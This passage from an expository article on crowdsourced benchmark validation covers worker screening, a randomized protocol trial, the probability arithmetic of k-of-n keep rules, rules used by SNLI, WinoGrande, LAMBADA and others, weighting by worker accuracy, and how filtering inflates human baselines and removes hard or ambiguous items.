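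The team then hid checks inside ordinary tasks, such as a claim that contradicted the speaker's side of the debate, which almost nobody could honestly report hearing. It also flagged workers as suspicious if they approved fewer than 5% or more than 95% of claims, spent under a minute on a speech that lasted several, shared an internet address, or agreed almost perfectly with one other worker. The team judged only 86 of 211 workers reliable. It assembled a group of 28 from these workers and later recruits, and the group's kappa was 0.45, slightly above the experts'.

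Any one of these signals can have an innocent explanation; for example, two honest workers may live in the same house. Blocking is easier to justify when several signals coincide or when a worker fails checks with clear answers. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* used temporary blocks of 14 days or more for workers who answered in under a second. It also limited each worker to 200 tasks a day so that no one person's habits would dominate the labels.

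Higher pay alone does not guarantee good workers. Lavee and colleagues thought their relatively high rate might have attracted people who had no intention of reading the speeches. After choosing their 28 workers, they regularly paid bonuses for quality and quantity. QAMPARI's checkers earned an average of $12.50 an hour.

### A randomized trial of crowdsourcing protocols

Most of this advice comes from projects that tried one procedure and reported that it worked. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) instead randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. They collected about 1,500 questions from each group.

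The first group only wrote questions. The second also explained the reasoning behind each one. The third and fourth took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds. After each round, they received feedback and the weakest writers dropped out. In the third group, experts graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the rest. In the fourth group, experts graded everything.

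Other workers checked all the questions blind and could mark a question invalid. To qualify, they had to get at least three of five test questions right. Someone guessing would pass about 6% of the time if the test had the same five options as the main task. Expert-labeled questions made up 10% of the main task. The team removed seven workers who got fewer than half of these right and gave bonuses to those who did well on them. The team discarded about 5% of all questions because a majority of workers marked them invalid or there was no majority.

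The aim was to get questions that people agree on but that are hard for models. The table shows by how many percentage points two models of the time trailed people on questions where all annotators had agreed.

| Protocol | Cost per question | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Training, mostly graded by workers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
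| Training, graded by experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert grading gave the best result on both models and cost less than grading by workers, even at $4.23 with the experts' time included. The experts' grades were also more consistent, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.65, compared with 0.33 for the workers' grades. Asking for explanations achieved little, and 48 of 100 sampled explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

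Each gap is based on only about 270 to 340 questions, and the trial tested people who write questions rather than people who check them. Still, it suggests that a few hours of experts grading trial work and explaining mistakes helps more than having workers do this for each other. The experts spent about 30 minutes per worker in each round.

### Ranking workers by the keys under test

Expert labels also have the advantage of not depending on the key. The check is meant to find out whether the keys are correct, and ranking workers by how often they give the key instead assumes that they are. HellaSwag did a version of this when it gave more weight to workers who chose the real ending.

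If a benchmark has 1,000 items and 100 of them have a second defensible answer, ranking workers by how often they match the answer key can favor the less careful ones. A careful worker might match the key on 96% of the sound items and half of the faulty ones, for a total of 914. A less careful worker, who always picks the most obvious answer, might match it on 93% of the sound items and 90% of the faulty ones, for a total of 927. The less careful worker therefore ranks first. If the builder then drops the lower-ranked workers, agreement rises and more faulty items pass.

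Comparing workers with each other avoids relying on the answer key, but it still penalizes the one person in three who thinks of drums. Judging workers on items that experts labeled without seeing the key is better, especially if some items have two good answers and the correct response is to report the fault.

### Workers who use AI

Since chatbots became common, a builder also has to ask whether workers are answering the questions themselves. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, for example copying a question and pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%.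 They could not confirm who had actually used AI.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each named by 64%. Speed may be a poor guide, since the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes, against 6), though the difference was not statistically significant.

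Traditional attention checks are weak against AI because a chatbot can follow an instruction such as "select disagree" as well as a person can. Only 67% of the flagged workers answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the rest, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The flagged workers may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Comprehension checks therefore still catch some of them.

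Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, the share they flagged for using it fell from 8% to zero, but that is a difference of four people. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, some apparently by tampering with the page, and 29.4% gave useless replies such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents, flagged anyone who selected and copied text, and excluded workers who failed two of three attention checks in a batch of 30 posts.

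Fully automated respondents are a separate problem, and researchers disagree about how common they are. Prolific's own study found very few outside Mechanical Turk, using a detector that had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, said in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) that the flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders could not test the detector. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study run on Prolific without bot protection, in which an alarming share of answers seemed to come from bots.

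A detector's usefulness also depends on how common AI use is. Prolific reports that one of its earlier authenticity checks wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine cases, and that 98.7% of its flags were correct. The second figure depends on the share of AI cases in the test. If only 1% of participants used AI and the check caught them all, it would flag about 16 people in 1,000, of whom 6 would be innocent. In that case, a flag would be a reason to look more closely but hardly enough on its own to refuse payment.

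Chatbot use is especially hard to detect in multiple-choice checking, because a worker can photograph the item, ask the chatbot and click an option without pasting anything. The builder can make this harder to hide by having workers type a short answer before the options appear. The builder can then examine their keystrokes and also see whether people think of "drums" unprompted.

AI assistance undermines the check because voting assumes that workers answer independently. Suppose 7 in 10 people choose golf for "practice swings", and the chatbot that workers use always chooses it. Three people answering for themselves will all choose golf 34% of the time. That rises to 38% if each worker has an 8% chance of using the chatbot, and to 86% if the chance is 83.7%. The builder would then see excellent agreement and keep the faulty item, without knowing that a model had in effect done the checking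 they paid people to do.

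## Choosing the rule for keeping a question

After workers answer a question, the benchmark's builder must decide how many of them have to match the answer key for the question to be kept. Simple probability shows how much this number matters and why requiring a bare majority removes fewer faulty questions than one might expect.

### The arithmetic of a k-of-n rule

Let *v* be the share of candidates that are sound. Suppose a worker gives the key with probability *p* on a sound item and *r* on a faulty one, and that workers answer independently. If *n* workers answer a sound item, exactly *j* of them give the key with probability

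C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* workers out of *n*. Adding up these probabilities from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n* gives *P*, the chance that a sound item passes. The same sum with *r* in place of *p* gives *R*, the chance that a faulty item passes. Then

share of candidates kept = *vP* + (1 − *v*)*R*

residual error rate = (1 − *v*)*R* / [*vP* + (1 − *v*)*R*].

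Suppose 80% of candidate items are sound, and workers' answers match the answer key on 90% of sound items and 40% of faulty ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a sound item passes if all three workers match the key (0.9³ = 0.729) or exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), so its probability of passing, *P*, is 0.972. For a faulty item, the same sum is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. The rule therefore keeps 0.8 × 0.972 + 0.2 × 0.352 = 0.848, or 84.8%, of the candidate items. Faulty items make up 0.0704 / 0.848, or 8.3%, of those kept.

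The last column of the table is *n* divided by the share kept, which is the number of answers the builder pays for per item in the finished benchmark.

| Rule | Sound items kept | All candidates kept | Residual error rate | Labels per kept item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 80% | 10.0% | 1.3 |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 85% | 8.3% | 3.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 60% | 2.1% | 5.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 86% | 7.4% | 5.8 |
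| 4 of 5 | 92% | 75% | 2.3% | 6.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 47% | 0.4% | 10.5 |

Replacing one worker with a majority of three nearly triples the cost but only lowers the residual error rate from 10.0% to 8.3%. Most of the extra money goes to keeping sound questions that one worker got wrong.

The 4-of-5 rule is about as pure as 3 of 3 and keeps a quarter more items, but checking costs more per item kept. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a candidate costs. To end up with 752 items, a builder needs 1,000 candidates and 5,000 answers under 4 of 5, or about 1,262 candidates and 3,785 answers under 3 of 3. At the earlier price of 20 cents for three answers, 3 of 3 saves $81 on checking but needs 262 more candidates. The 3-of-3 rule is therefore cheaper if a candidate costs less than about 31 cents, which is usually true when a program generates the candidates. The wikiHow dataset, whose candidates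 were almost free, used 3 of 3. This comparison doesn't account for which sound items each rule discards, and those tend to be harder.

### One miss outweighs two matches

The weakness of a bare majority comes from how much each answer reveals. With the same numbers, a match is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely on a sound item as on a faulty one. A miss is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely on a faulty item as on a sound one. The odds that an item is sound are therefore

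*v* / (1 − *v*) × 2.25^(matches) / 6^(misses).

Two matches with the key multiply the odds that an item is sound by about 5, and one miss divides them by 6. If workers split two to one in favor of the key, the item has a 23% chance of being faulty, slightly worse than the 20% for an unchecked candidate. The 2-of-3 rule keeps all such items. The chance of a fault is 44% after a three-to-two split but only 5.5% after a four-to-one split, so one dissenter is acceptable among five workers but not among three.

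The value of *r* depends heavily on the kind of fault. The next table gives the chance that a faulty item passes each rule. The 5% for a wrong key is invented, like the earlier 70% for "practice swings".

| Faulty item | One worker gives the key | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Four options and no way to tell | 25% | 16% | 1.6% | 10% | 1.6% |
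| Two equally good answers | 50% | 50% | 13% | 50% | 19% |
| "Practice swings" | 70% | 78% | 34% | 84% | 53% |

Any of these rules removes nearly all the wrong keys. A bare majority removes few items with two good answers, and if the key is the more popular of the two, adding workers makes the item more likely to pass, because majority voting tends to find the most popular answer. The "practice swings" item, for example, would pass 70% of the time with one worker, 78% with a majority of three and 84% with a majority of five.

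A single average for *r* therefore makes strict rules look better than they are. Suppose half the faulty items have wrong keys, which workers match 10% of the time, and the other half resemble "practice swings", which they match 70% of the time. The average is still 40%, but the residual error rate rises from 2.1% to 5.6% under 3 of 3, from 2.3% to 6.7% under 4 of 5, and from 0.4% to 3.4% under 5 of 5. Nearly all the faulty items that remain have a second good answer.

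A builder can estimate *v*, *p* and *r* from a pilot in which experts sort candidates into sound and faulty and workers then answer them blind. The estimate of *r* will be rough. If 20 of 100 candidates are faulty and three workers answer each, *r* rests on 60 answers and is at best accurate to within about 12 percentage points. It helps if the experts also record the kind of fault, because two or three items like "practice swings" are better evidence about the final error rate than a dozen wrong keys.

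### Rules that benchmarks have used

Published rules vary widely, partly because benchmarks have different requirements for their questions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wanted reliable labels for SNLI, the dataset described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI pairs a photo caption with a second sentence that a worker wrote to be definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose one of these three labels. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's, became the pair's final label.

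This rule can correct an item's answer as well as reject the item. The vote replaced the writer's answer on 6.8% of pairs and produced no answer on only 2.0%. It also kept pairs on which people disagreed. In one pair, the caption describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the second sentence describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people called the second sentence possibly true, one definitely true and one definitely false. All five people agreed on 58.3% of pairs, so requiring unanimity would have removed the other 41.7%.

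Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected sentences with a blank and two names or objects that could fill it. In one example, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for whichever of them had less time to get ready for school. The team kept a question only if at least two of three workers chose the intended answer, the workers agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the blank were not enough to give the answer away. If something "was going so fast", for instance, a race car is a better guess than a school bus whatever the rest of the sentence says. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed. Workers earned 3 cents for each check and 40 cents for writing a pair of sentences.

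The Story Cloze Test, from *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), gives four sentences of a story and asks which of two endings is right. To check the items, the team showed each checker a complete story with only one of the endings and asked whether it made sense. They kept an item only if three people accepted the right ending and three rejected the wrong one, which left 3,742 of 13,500. This tests the wrong ending directly, so an item with a wrong ending as reasonable as "Play Drums" would probably have been dropped. The rule also requires all six judgments to go as expected. If every item were sound and each judgment went the right way 81% of the time, only 28% of items would pass, which is the share that did. The team wanted to exclude borderline cases, and people scored 100% on the remaining items.

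Two workers were enough for LAMBADA, a test in which the reader guesses the last word of a passage from a novel. It offers no answer options, so people rarely guess the exact word by luck. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage if two people in a row guessed the word from the full text and none of ten others guessed it from the last sentence alone, with three tries each. About one passage in 25 passed. In a pilot with only one reader of the full text, some of the passages kept were hard ones that an unusually able or lucky person had guessed. A sensible synonym counted as a miss, because deciding which other words fit would have taken several more raters for each of over 200,000 passages.

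Recent benchmarks have also used small panels. The exam questions in *UrduMMLU* (2026) came without answer keys, so two annotators who knew the subject answered each one, and the answer they agreed on became the key. The team dropped any question that the annotators disagreed on, or that either one flagged or was unsure about. Of the 3,106 exclusions, 1,611 were disagreements, and nearly all the rest were flags or "unsure" answers.

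*BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether an assistant that remembers a user's preferences knows when they apply. Three of its authors labeled the candidates independently and kept those on which all three agreed. This removed 5.7% of the candidates, mostly borderline cases. A 3-of-3 rule discards few items when checkers are this consistent. If every item were sound, each checker would need to be right about 98% of the time for all three to agree that often. People who designed a benchmark together may also share a view of it that outsiders don't.

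*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used five annotators and a threshold of 0.8, but only to check whether the questions were clearly worded. Its questions ask for every correct option. It kept a question if the share of annotators who agreed that it was clear exceeded 0.8. Read literally, that means all five had to agree, because four out of five is exactly 0.8. In the first table above, requiring 5 of 5 instead of 4 of 5 reduces the share of candidates kept from 75% to 47%, so it is safer to state a rule as a count.

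A clearly worded question can still have a wrong answer key, so experienced annotators checked the 1,650 questions that remained. Two annotators checked each question, and a third resolved disputes. They could see the original key and four models' answers, though they were instructed to try the question first. Ordinary workers could not have done this job, since Mechanical Turk workers who answered the finished questions gave the complete key only 17.9% of the time.

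| Benchmark | Checkers per item | Rule | Share kept | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Writer and 4 workers | 3 of 5 set the key | 98% | Reliable labels for development and testing |
| WinoGrande | 3 workers | 2 of 3, clear options, no giveaway words | 68% | Easy for people, hard for machines |
| Story Cloze Test | 3 workers per ending | All 6 ratings as expected | 28% | No borderline endings |
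| LAMBADA | 2 workers, then up to 10 | 2 of 2 with full text, 0 of 10 without | About 4% | Word predictable only from wider context |
| SATA-BENCH, wording | 5 annotators | More than 0.8 call it clear | About 21% | No ambiguous questions |
| UrduMMLU | 2 subject annotators | 2 of 2, no flags | 82% | Keys for exams that had none |
| BenchPreS | 3 authors | 3 of 3 | 94% | Labels that hold across formal settings |
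| Humanity's First Exam | 4 people | 3 of 4 | 80% | Easy for people without tools |

The shares do not show which benchmarks had the strictest rules, because their candidates differed so much. LAMBADA started with passages that were never meant to be questions, while BenchPreS started with items its authors had designed.

### Low thresholds and percentages

Some benchmarks keep a question even if most people fail it. In each *ARC-AGI-2* puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. A puzzle advanced if at least two people solved part of it within two attempts. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each interactive environment, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they saw it.

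Both teams wanted to show that ordinary people can solve the tasks, and a few successes are good evidence of that when guessing rarely works. Suppose a task passes if at least 2 of 10 people solve it. If the chance of a lucky solution is 1%, an unsolvable task will pass only 0.4% of the time, while a hard task that 30% of people can solve will pass 85% of the time. But the rule offers almost no protection against ambiguity. If a puzzle has two defensible solutions and 40% of people find the intended one, it will pass 95% of the time.

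The number of people should also be the same for every item. Between 2 and 10 people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. If half of people can solve a puzzle, the chance of at least two successes is 25% when two people try it and 99% when ten do. ARC-AGI-3 kept the number fixed and returned failed environments to their developers, who could use video replays to see where people got stuck.

A threshold stated as a percentage has a similar problem when the number of responses varies. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), online volunteers judged how a fictional character would react, with an average of 5.32 responses per scenario. The team dropped scenarios with fewer than three responses and kept a yes-or-no scenario if more than 70% agreed. That rule requires agreement from all three volunteers when there are three responses, three when there are four, and five when there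 are seven.

The volunteers' votes also set the answer key, so either "yes" or "no" could reach the threshold. Four people voting by coin toss would split three to one or better 62.5% of the time, which is enough for the scenario to pass. It would pass 37.5% of the time with five people and 25% with three. A builder who has no answer key in advance therefore needs a stricter rule than one who checks votes against a known answer.

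### Paying for extra answers only when needed

Most questions do not need the full panel. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) collected 119,633 questions about news articles from workers who had seen only the headline and summary points. An average of 2.73 other workers per question then read the full article and highlighted the answer. For the 43.2% of questions on which no two of these workers agreed, an average of 2.48 further workers picked the best of the different answers or rejected them all.

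Sending only the disputed questions to the second group brought the average to about 3.8 judgments per question, compared with 5.2 if every question had gone to both groups. For 86.0% of questions, at least two people agreed on an answer in the text, and for another 9.5%, at least two agreed that the text had no answer. The team kept the remaining 4.5% but marked them so that researchers could use them to train models to recognize badly posed questions.

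*LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow long online discussions, started with even fewer answers per item. A trained contributor wrote each item, and a second answered it blind. They agreed on 1,419 of 1,553 items. A third person examined the 134 mismatches, of which 43 were kept. The other 91 were dropped, along with 24 other items that their writers had flagged. An audit of a sample of 100 released items found no wrong answer keys and two items that needed small wording changes. With a sample that size, the true rate of wrong keys could still be as high as about 3%.

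This arrangement works when the candidate questions are already good, because most of those that pass are not checked again. With the numbers in the first table, 10% of the questions kept after a single matching answer are faulty, and reviewing the mismatches doesn't remove them.

Extra answers can make the benchmark worse if rejected items get a second chance. Suppose a builder applies a 2-of-3 rule, then sends the rejected items to three new workers under the same rule and ignores the first votes. A faulty item then passes 58% of the time instead of 35%, and the residual error rate rises to 12.7%, higher than with a single worker.

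The builder could fix this by counting all the votes together. Questions would be kept if all three workers match the answer key and dropped if two or more don't. If exactly one doesn't, the question would go to two more workers and be kept only if both match the key. With the same numbers, this rule keeps 76% of candidates with a residual error rate of 2.9%, using 4.6 labels per kept question. The error rate is nearly as low as with 4 of 5, which keeps about the same share of candidates, and the rule uses fewer labels per kept question than 3 of 3.

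Any k-of-n rule also becomes cheaper if the builder collects answers one at a time and stops once the result can no longer change. The builder can stop at the first miss under a 3-of-3 rule, and at the second miss or the fourth match under a 4-of-5 rule. The decisions are the same as with a full panel.

| Rule | Labels per kept item, full panel | Labels per kept item, stopping early |
|---|---|---|
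| 2 of 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 of 3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

LAMBADA depended on the order of its checks. The first reader's guess eliminated 84% to 86% of the passages, at 2.2 cents each. If the team had started with the last-sentence test, it would have paid up to ten people 0.75 cents each, or up to 7.5 cents per passage. Paperno and colleagues found that other orders cost more. Even with the order they used, each passage in the finished dataset cost an average of $1.24.

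A builder who stops collecting answers early has to post the work in rounds, which takes longer, and ends up with too few answers on some items to tell a careless mistake from a real disagreement. The incomplete votes are also a poor basis for a human baseline, because the number of answers collected for each item depends on what people answered.

### Weighting workers by accuracy

A k-of-n rule counts every worker equally. If some workers are much more accurate than others, the builder can give their answers more weight. Suppose three independent workers answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. One is right 95% of the time and says yes. The other two are each right 65% of the time and say no. The first answer favors yes by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 to 1, and the other two together favor no by (0.65 / 0.35)², or about 3.4 to 1. Combined, the three answers favor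 yes by about 5.5 to 1, although the majority said no.

The builder seldom knows these accuracies. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the answers alone, which Sheshadri and Lease (2013), in *SQUARE*, compared with majority voting and several other methods. It gives each worker a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that worker chooses each label for each true label. This can capture someone who is reliable on "yes" items but careless on "no" items. In a common version, the calculation runs as follows:

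1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Estimate each worker's confusion matrix, and how common each label is, from those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving each answer the weight that its worker's matrix implies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Across seven sets of real crowd labels with two categories, majority voting was right 79.2% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method was right 82.2% of the time. A simpler method with one accuracy figure per worker did slightly worse than majority voting, at 77.2%. Where the workers were accurate, weighting their votes made little difference.

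Sheshadri and Lease also replaced the real answers with simulated ones of varying quality. When workers were right 65% of the time on average, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 85.3% of the true labels, compared with 67.2% for majority voting. At 95%, the figures were 99.9% and 97.8%. At 55%, both methods recovered only about 45%. The method therefore helps most when workers' answers are mediocre but still informative. It also needs many answers from each worker, but on most platforms many people label only a few items.

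A confusion matrix requires the same labels for every item, so the method does not directly fit multiple-choice questions whose options change. A builder can instead record only whether each answer matched the key, which gives each worker a separate *p* and *r*. But the method still infers which items are sound from the pattern of matches. If most people match the key on "practice swings", it will probably classify the item as sound and count the drummer's answer as a mistake, much as ranking workers by the key does.

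### When workers make the same mistake

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the answer key wrongly lists Sydney. If, for illustration, 80% of workers also believe it is Sydney, the question will pass a 3-of-3 rule 51% of the time and a 5-of-5 rule 33% of the time. If the key correctly listed Canberra and only 20% of workers knew that, the question would pass the 3-of-3 rule less than 1% of the time. The faulty version would be more likely to pass however the builder weighted the workers, unless some of them had already answered similar questions accurately.

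Two workers can also both reject a label that is correct. For *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, GPT-4o extracted details such as dates from articles, and two Prolific workers reviewed each extraction in a sample. The team counted a label as incorrect only if both workers rejected it. By that rule, 13.8% of the claim-date labels in the sample were incorrect. But when the team then checked the entire test set by hand, it found that only 0.7% of all labels were wrong.

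Some dates in the sample may have been wrong. But if nearly all were right and the workers erred independently, each worker would have had to reject more than a third of the correct dates to produce that figure. The workers may have been that careless, even though the team had excluded 33 of 79 people for failing attention checks. It is at least as likely that the same articles or instructions confused both workers.

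The pattern of votes can show that checkers are not equally accurate on every question. The people who checked Humanity's First Exam were right 80.3% of the time. If that rate had applied to every question, all four checkers would have been right on 42% of questions and exactly three on 41%. Kelly and colleagues report 50.5% and 29.2%. Assuming instead that people are right 90% of the time on 76% of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest gives 51% and 28%, which is much closer.

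The second group may include hard questions as well as faulty ones, since both produce the same pattern. The team therefore had a separate reviewer read every answer and record whether a mismatch was the person's mistake or a problem with the question. A vote count cannot distinguish between the two, and it is even less useful for an item like the Sydney question, when everyone gives the wrong key. To find those items, the builder needs someone who knows the answer to check a sample of the items on which all the workers agreed.

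## What the rule removes besides faulty questions

A k-of-n rule also removes sound questions, and most of those are hard. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains no faulty ones. Half are easy, and 95% of workers choose the answer in the key. The other half are hard, and 60% do. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an easy question passes 86% of the time (0.95³) and a hard one 22% of the time (0.6³), so about 429 easy questions and 108 hard ones remain. The share of hard questions falls from half of the pool to a fifth of the finished benchmark.

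People also seem to get better. New workers would score 77.5% on the whole pool and about 88% on the items that passed, even though nothing about the workers has changed. If *p* is the share of workers who give the key on an item, new workers' accuracy after an *n*-of-*n* rule is

(average of *p*^(*n* + 1)) / (average of *p*^*n*),

where both averages run over the whole pool. This equals the plain average of *p* only if every item is equally hard.

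The table compares several rules applied to the same pool. The last column gives the human accuracy a builder would get by computing it from the same answers used to choose which items to keep.

| Rule | Items kept | Hard items among those kept | New workers' accuracy | Accuracy of the answers used in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 50% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 82% | 39% | 81% | 88% |
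| 3 of 5 | 84% | 41% | 81% | 86% |
| 4 of 5 | 66% | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| 3 of 3 | 54% | 20% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 43% | 9% | 92% | 100% |

In the earlier example with faulty questions, the 4-of-5 and 3-of-3 rules left about the same residual error rate. Here, however, 4 of 5 keeps 34% of the hard questions and 3 of 3 keeps 22%. A builder who needs hard questions may therefore find it worth paying for the two extra answers per question, even when candidate questions are free.

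Having fewer hard items makes it harder to tell good models apart. Suppose two models both get 95% of the easy items right, but one gets 80% of the hard items right and the other 60%. Their scores differ by 10 points on the whole pool, but by only 4 points on the items that pass 3 of 3.

### Inflated human baselines

The rule also changes how models compare with people. A model that gets 85% of both the easy and the hard items right beats the average worker by 7.5 points on the whole pool. On the items that pass 3 of 3, it still scores 85%, but new workers beat it by 3 points. If the builder reuses the answers from the check to measure human accuracy, people score 100%, because the rule dropped every item that anyone missed, and the model appears to trail by 15 points.

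The problem doesn't arise if the builder measures people's accuracy without using their answers to select questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, did this for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that mixes ordinary questions with ones that workers wrote to look answerable even though the paragraph doesn't contain an answer. Additional workers answered every question in the development and test splits, giving an average of 4.8 answers per question. Their majority vote matched the key exactly on 86.9% of test questions.

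That figure includes some faults in the data as well as people's mistakes. When the team inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 had an answer. Questions with that label make up about half of the test split, so if the same rate holds there, about 3.4% of the split has this fault, which could account for roughly a quarter of the misses.

A majority vote also gives a higher baseline than a typical person would reach. In the worked example, one worker scores 77.5% on the whole pool, while a majority of five scores 84%. Rajpurkar and colleagues say that the human score for the previous version of SQuAD came from single answers and probably underestimates human performance. That depends on whether the baseline should represent one person or a group, so benchmark builders should state which one they mean.

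*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) went further and counted ambiguous questions against people. A program used templates to write pairs of questions about photographs. Five workers answered each question in a sample of these pairs, and they could also choose "ambiguous". A question counted as a miss if most workers chose that option or if no answer had a majority. People scored 86% on pairs that reworded a question and 78% on pairs that negated it. Their scores would have been higher without the ambiguous questions. Counting these as misses is reasonable for a test set that nobody has cleaned, because the models have to answer them too.

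When a builder does filter, it is safest to have new workers from the same population answer the finished items, and to report human accuracy on a random sample of the unfiltered pool as well. At the earlier rate of 20 cents for three answers, one new answer to each of 300 items costs $20 and estimates accuracy to within about 4 points. The human score on the finished items is the fair comparison for a model tested on them. Comparing that score with the pool score shows how much the check may have raised human accuracy, although both faulty and hard items lower the pool score.

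### Disagreement that more votes do not settle

The sound items discussed so far each have one right answer that some workers miss. On other items, careful people give different answers and none of them is mistaken. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the ChaosNLI dataset, which has 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 sentence pairs. For each pair, only three of the original five labels had agreed. Workers decided whether a statement was definitely correct given a short context, definitely incorrect, or neither.

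In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five people called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neither". In another pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The first five people voted three to two for "definitely correct", but the new workers split 50 to 50. The extra votes corrected the label on the headphones pair and showed that the parachute pair has no single answer. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

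The team wanted to record real disagreement, so it could not judge workers by whether they agreed with each other. It tested them on hidden pairs that more than 95% of 50 people had labeled the same way, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. For the human baseline, it hired separate people, who gave 100 labels to each of 200 pairs from each part of the dataset. On the SNLI pairs, their majority label matched the new majority label 94% of the time but the original label only 77.5% of the time.

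Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits are repeatable. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely not true to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they were left with an average of 39 ratings per pair.

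For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted the rest with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several. If people's ratings differ from one true answer only through carelessness, the extra curves should not help predict the ten ratings set aside. They did not help for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the mixtures rarely predicted those ten ratings worse than a single curve did. The answer for one such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

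Workers might disagree because context is missing and they fill the gaps in different ways. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed workers the same inferences as single words, as sentences, and with a paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more attention to read, which could explain part of the increase, but the signs of two separate opinions were also about as strong with a paragraph as with a sentence.

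In other tasks, context does matter. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a review of work on labeling toxic comments, cites research in which judgments of most comments changed once raters saw more background. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 300 labels that workers had chosen to describe how two pieces of text were related, such as "cause". It classified 31% of the labels as disagreements caused by inherent ambiguity, and traced some other disagreements to missing context. Adding context is worth trying in a pilot, but it may not end the disagreement.

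An item can have more than one reasonable answer even when agreement is strong. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators took a statement about technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although technology includes much more than electronics. An item with that level of agreement passes a 3-of-3 rule 55% of the time.

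Some disagreements divide people into groups. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared two yes-or-no tasks. Workers formed no distinct groups when judging whether two product descriptions referred to the same item. When they judged whether a picture contained a fashion-related item, they fell into three groups with different patterns of answers, although most workers were reliable on both tasks.

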